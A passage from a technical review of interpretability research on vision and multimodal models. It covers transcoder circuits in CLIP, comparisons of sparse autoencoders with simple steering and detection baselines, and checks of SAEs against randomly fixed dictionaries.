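Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, used transcoders to study how CLIP recognises icons for abstract words, such as a burning face for "angry". Starting from the word's score, they passed credit backwards through the features, dividing each feature's credit among earlier features in proportion to their contributions. Colours and simple shapes dominated throughout, but objects such as fire gained a larger share in deeper layers.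 CLIP processed icons containing writing through a separate route, from visual features to features for text.

To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on the most important paths. Strong noise on features that carried half the credit reduced the probability of the right word about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the paths matter, but weaker evidence that their labels are right. Ding and colleagues labelled a feature only with concepts present in the image being analysed. A feature for both "red" and "circle" would be called "red" in a picture without circles, which hides that it is polysemantic. Their transcoders also kept 1,024 features active to predict vectors of 768 numbers, so different combinations of features could give the same output.

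For multimodal language models, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders for Gemma 3, and human experts derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in diffusion transformers. It found that the most influential features shift from text tokens to image tokens during generation. The shift was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where using the circuits to change the model's default colours still destroyed a third of the objects.

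The most obvious obstacle is the number of possible links between features. Suppose each token has 50 active features. A ten-token prompt then has 500 per layer and 250,000 possible links between two layers. An image with 256 patches has 12,800 features per layer and about 164 million possible links. Kim and colleagues avoid this by averaging over tokens, which made their calculation about 200 times faster but loses information about position.

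Gradients are also noisier in vision transformers. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the faithfulness of their CLIP circuits rose from 52% to 82%. Attention is harder to deal with, because a transcoder replaces only the MLP and circuit methods usually treat the attention pattern as given. These methods can show that information about a rabbit reached the grass patches, but not why attention moved it there. Text models have the same problem, but it matters more when every token can receive information from every other.

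### Simple methods and random dictionaries

SAEs have also had some disappointing results on language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on two versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer tested, and found that they were not competitive at either steering or detecting concepts. For steering, each method had to bring a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into the model's answers, which another language model rated for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best methods.

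Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor feature labels partly explain why SAEs had done badly at steering. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still did worse than prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches and required evidence that each feature could steer. Their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a user's chosen concept will have such a feature.

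No image benchmark seems to compare SAEs with simple methods across so many concepts. The existing evidence is mixed. SAE features beat a simpler method at editing SDXL Turbo's images but only matched one on LlavaGuard. The success of prompting carries over only to models that take prompts. DINOv2 doesn't take text prompts, so prompting isn't an alternative to SAEs for that model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs need to learn their features at all by comparing ordinary SAEs with ones trained with one part fixed at random values. Their tests of BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B included detection and editing. In the detection test, a single feature has to reveal a concept, and guessing scores 0.50. The editing test measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others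 intact.

| SAE | $R^2$ | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions also predicted the features in the second row almost as well as those of the trained SAE (0.88 compared with 0.90).

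Those features are less random than they seem, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. But a stricter limit of 0.95 lowered the scores only to 0.64 for detection and 0.68 for editing. Across three layers in two language models, full training was significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons and in about two-thirds of the detection and editing comparisons. Training therefore helps, but a random dictionary scores far too high on these measures.

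The evidence for image models is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared four of the *Prisma* SAEs for CLIP with untrained ones, but they only looked at example images and reported no scores. Some trained features in two of the layers were clearer, while many in the other two were ambiguous.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) scored trained SAEs for CLIP, an untrained SAE and random activations on labelled pictures of birds and everyday scenes. The average MonoSemanticity (MS) score barely distinguished the trained SAEs from the other two. This casts doubt on using average MS to compare SAEs, but less on using MS to rank individual features, which people's judgements supported.

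Two other tests did separate trained SAEs from random ones. The simpler test finds the features that best match a labelled attribute, such as a striped belly. The other checks whether those features respond when only that attribute changes. In text, swapping a word is often enough, but two photographs rarely differ in only one attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to give a bird a striped belly or remove an umbrella from a street, and checked the results by hand. If the "striped" features switch on in 40% of the edited pictures and the "solid" features switch off in 30%, the score is 0.7. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

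Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. The largest had only 4,096 features, far fewer than many vision SAEs have, so it is unclear how those larger SAEs would perform.

An entirely untrained SAE is also a weaker baseline than one with a single random part. The satellite study by Benson and colleagues comes closest to that stricter control. In it, SAEs with fixed random directions matched mapped concepts much as trained ones did. Nobody seems to have published scores for SAEs with frozen parts on CLIP, DINOv2 or diffusion models. The existing controls are narrower. Olson and colleagues compared DINOv2 features with random vectors, and Kim and colleagues compared their circuits with random sets of trained features.

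| Assumption | Result on images | Evidence | Specific to vision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token is a unit of meaning | Patch borders are arbitrary, and later patches carry information about the whole image | Split corners (Kim and colleagues); copied activations (*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*) | Arbitrary borders are; text tokens also mix in context, but usually only from earlier words |
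| The output vocabulary names features | Works in part for classifiers and CLIP, not for DINOv2 | Design of the models | Mostly; some text features promote no word either |
| The loss shows what a reconstruction loses | The loss sometimes falls | CLIP and DINO SAEs (Joseph and colleagues) | Mostly; the test loss differs from the one used in training |
| One sparsity setting suits all tokens | CLS and patch tokens can differ more than twentyfold | CLIP SAEs (Joseph and colleagues) | Shared, but the CLS token makes it worse |
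| People can read the top examples | Images share many properties, and the cause may lie outside the active patch | Traced causes (Han and colleagues) | Shared, but harder on images |
| Good scores show that an SAE has learned real features | Average MS barely separates trained from untrained SAEs; tests with labels and edits do | CLIP SAEs (Klotz and colleagues); language models (Korznikov and colleagues) | Shared; scores for SAEs with frozen parts are missing for the main image models |
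| SAE features steer better than simple methods | Mixed results in a few narrow tests | SDXL Turbo and LlavaGuard; language models (Wu and colleagues) | Shared, as far as anyone has tested |
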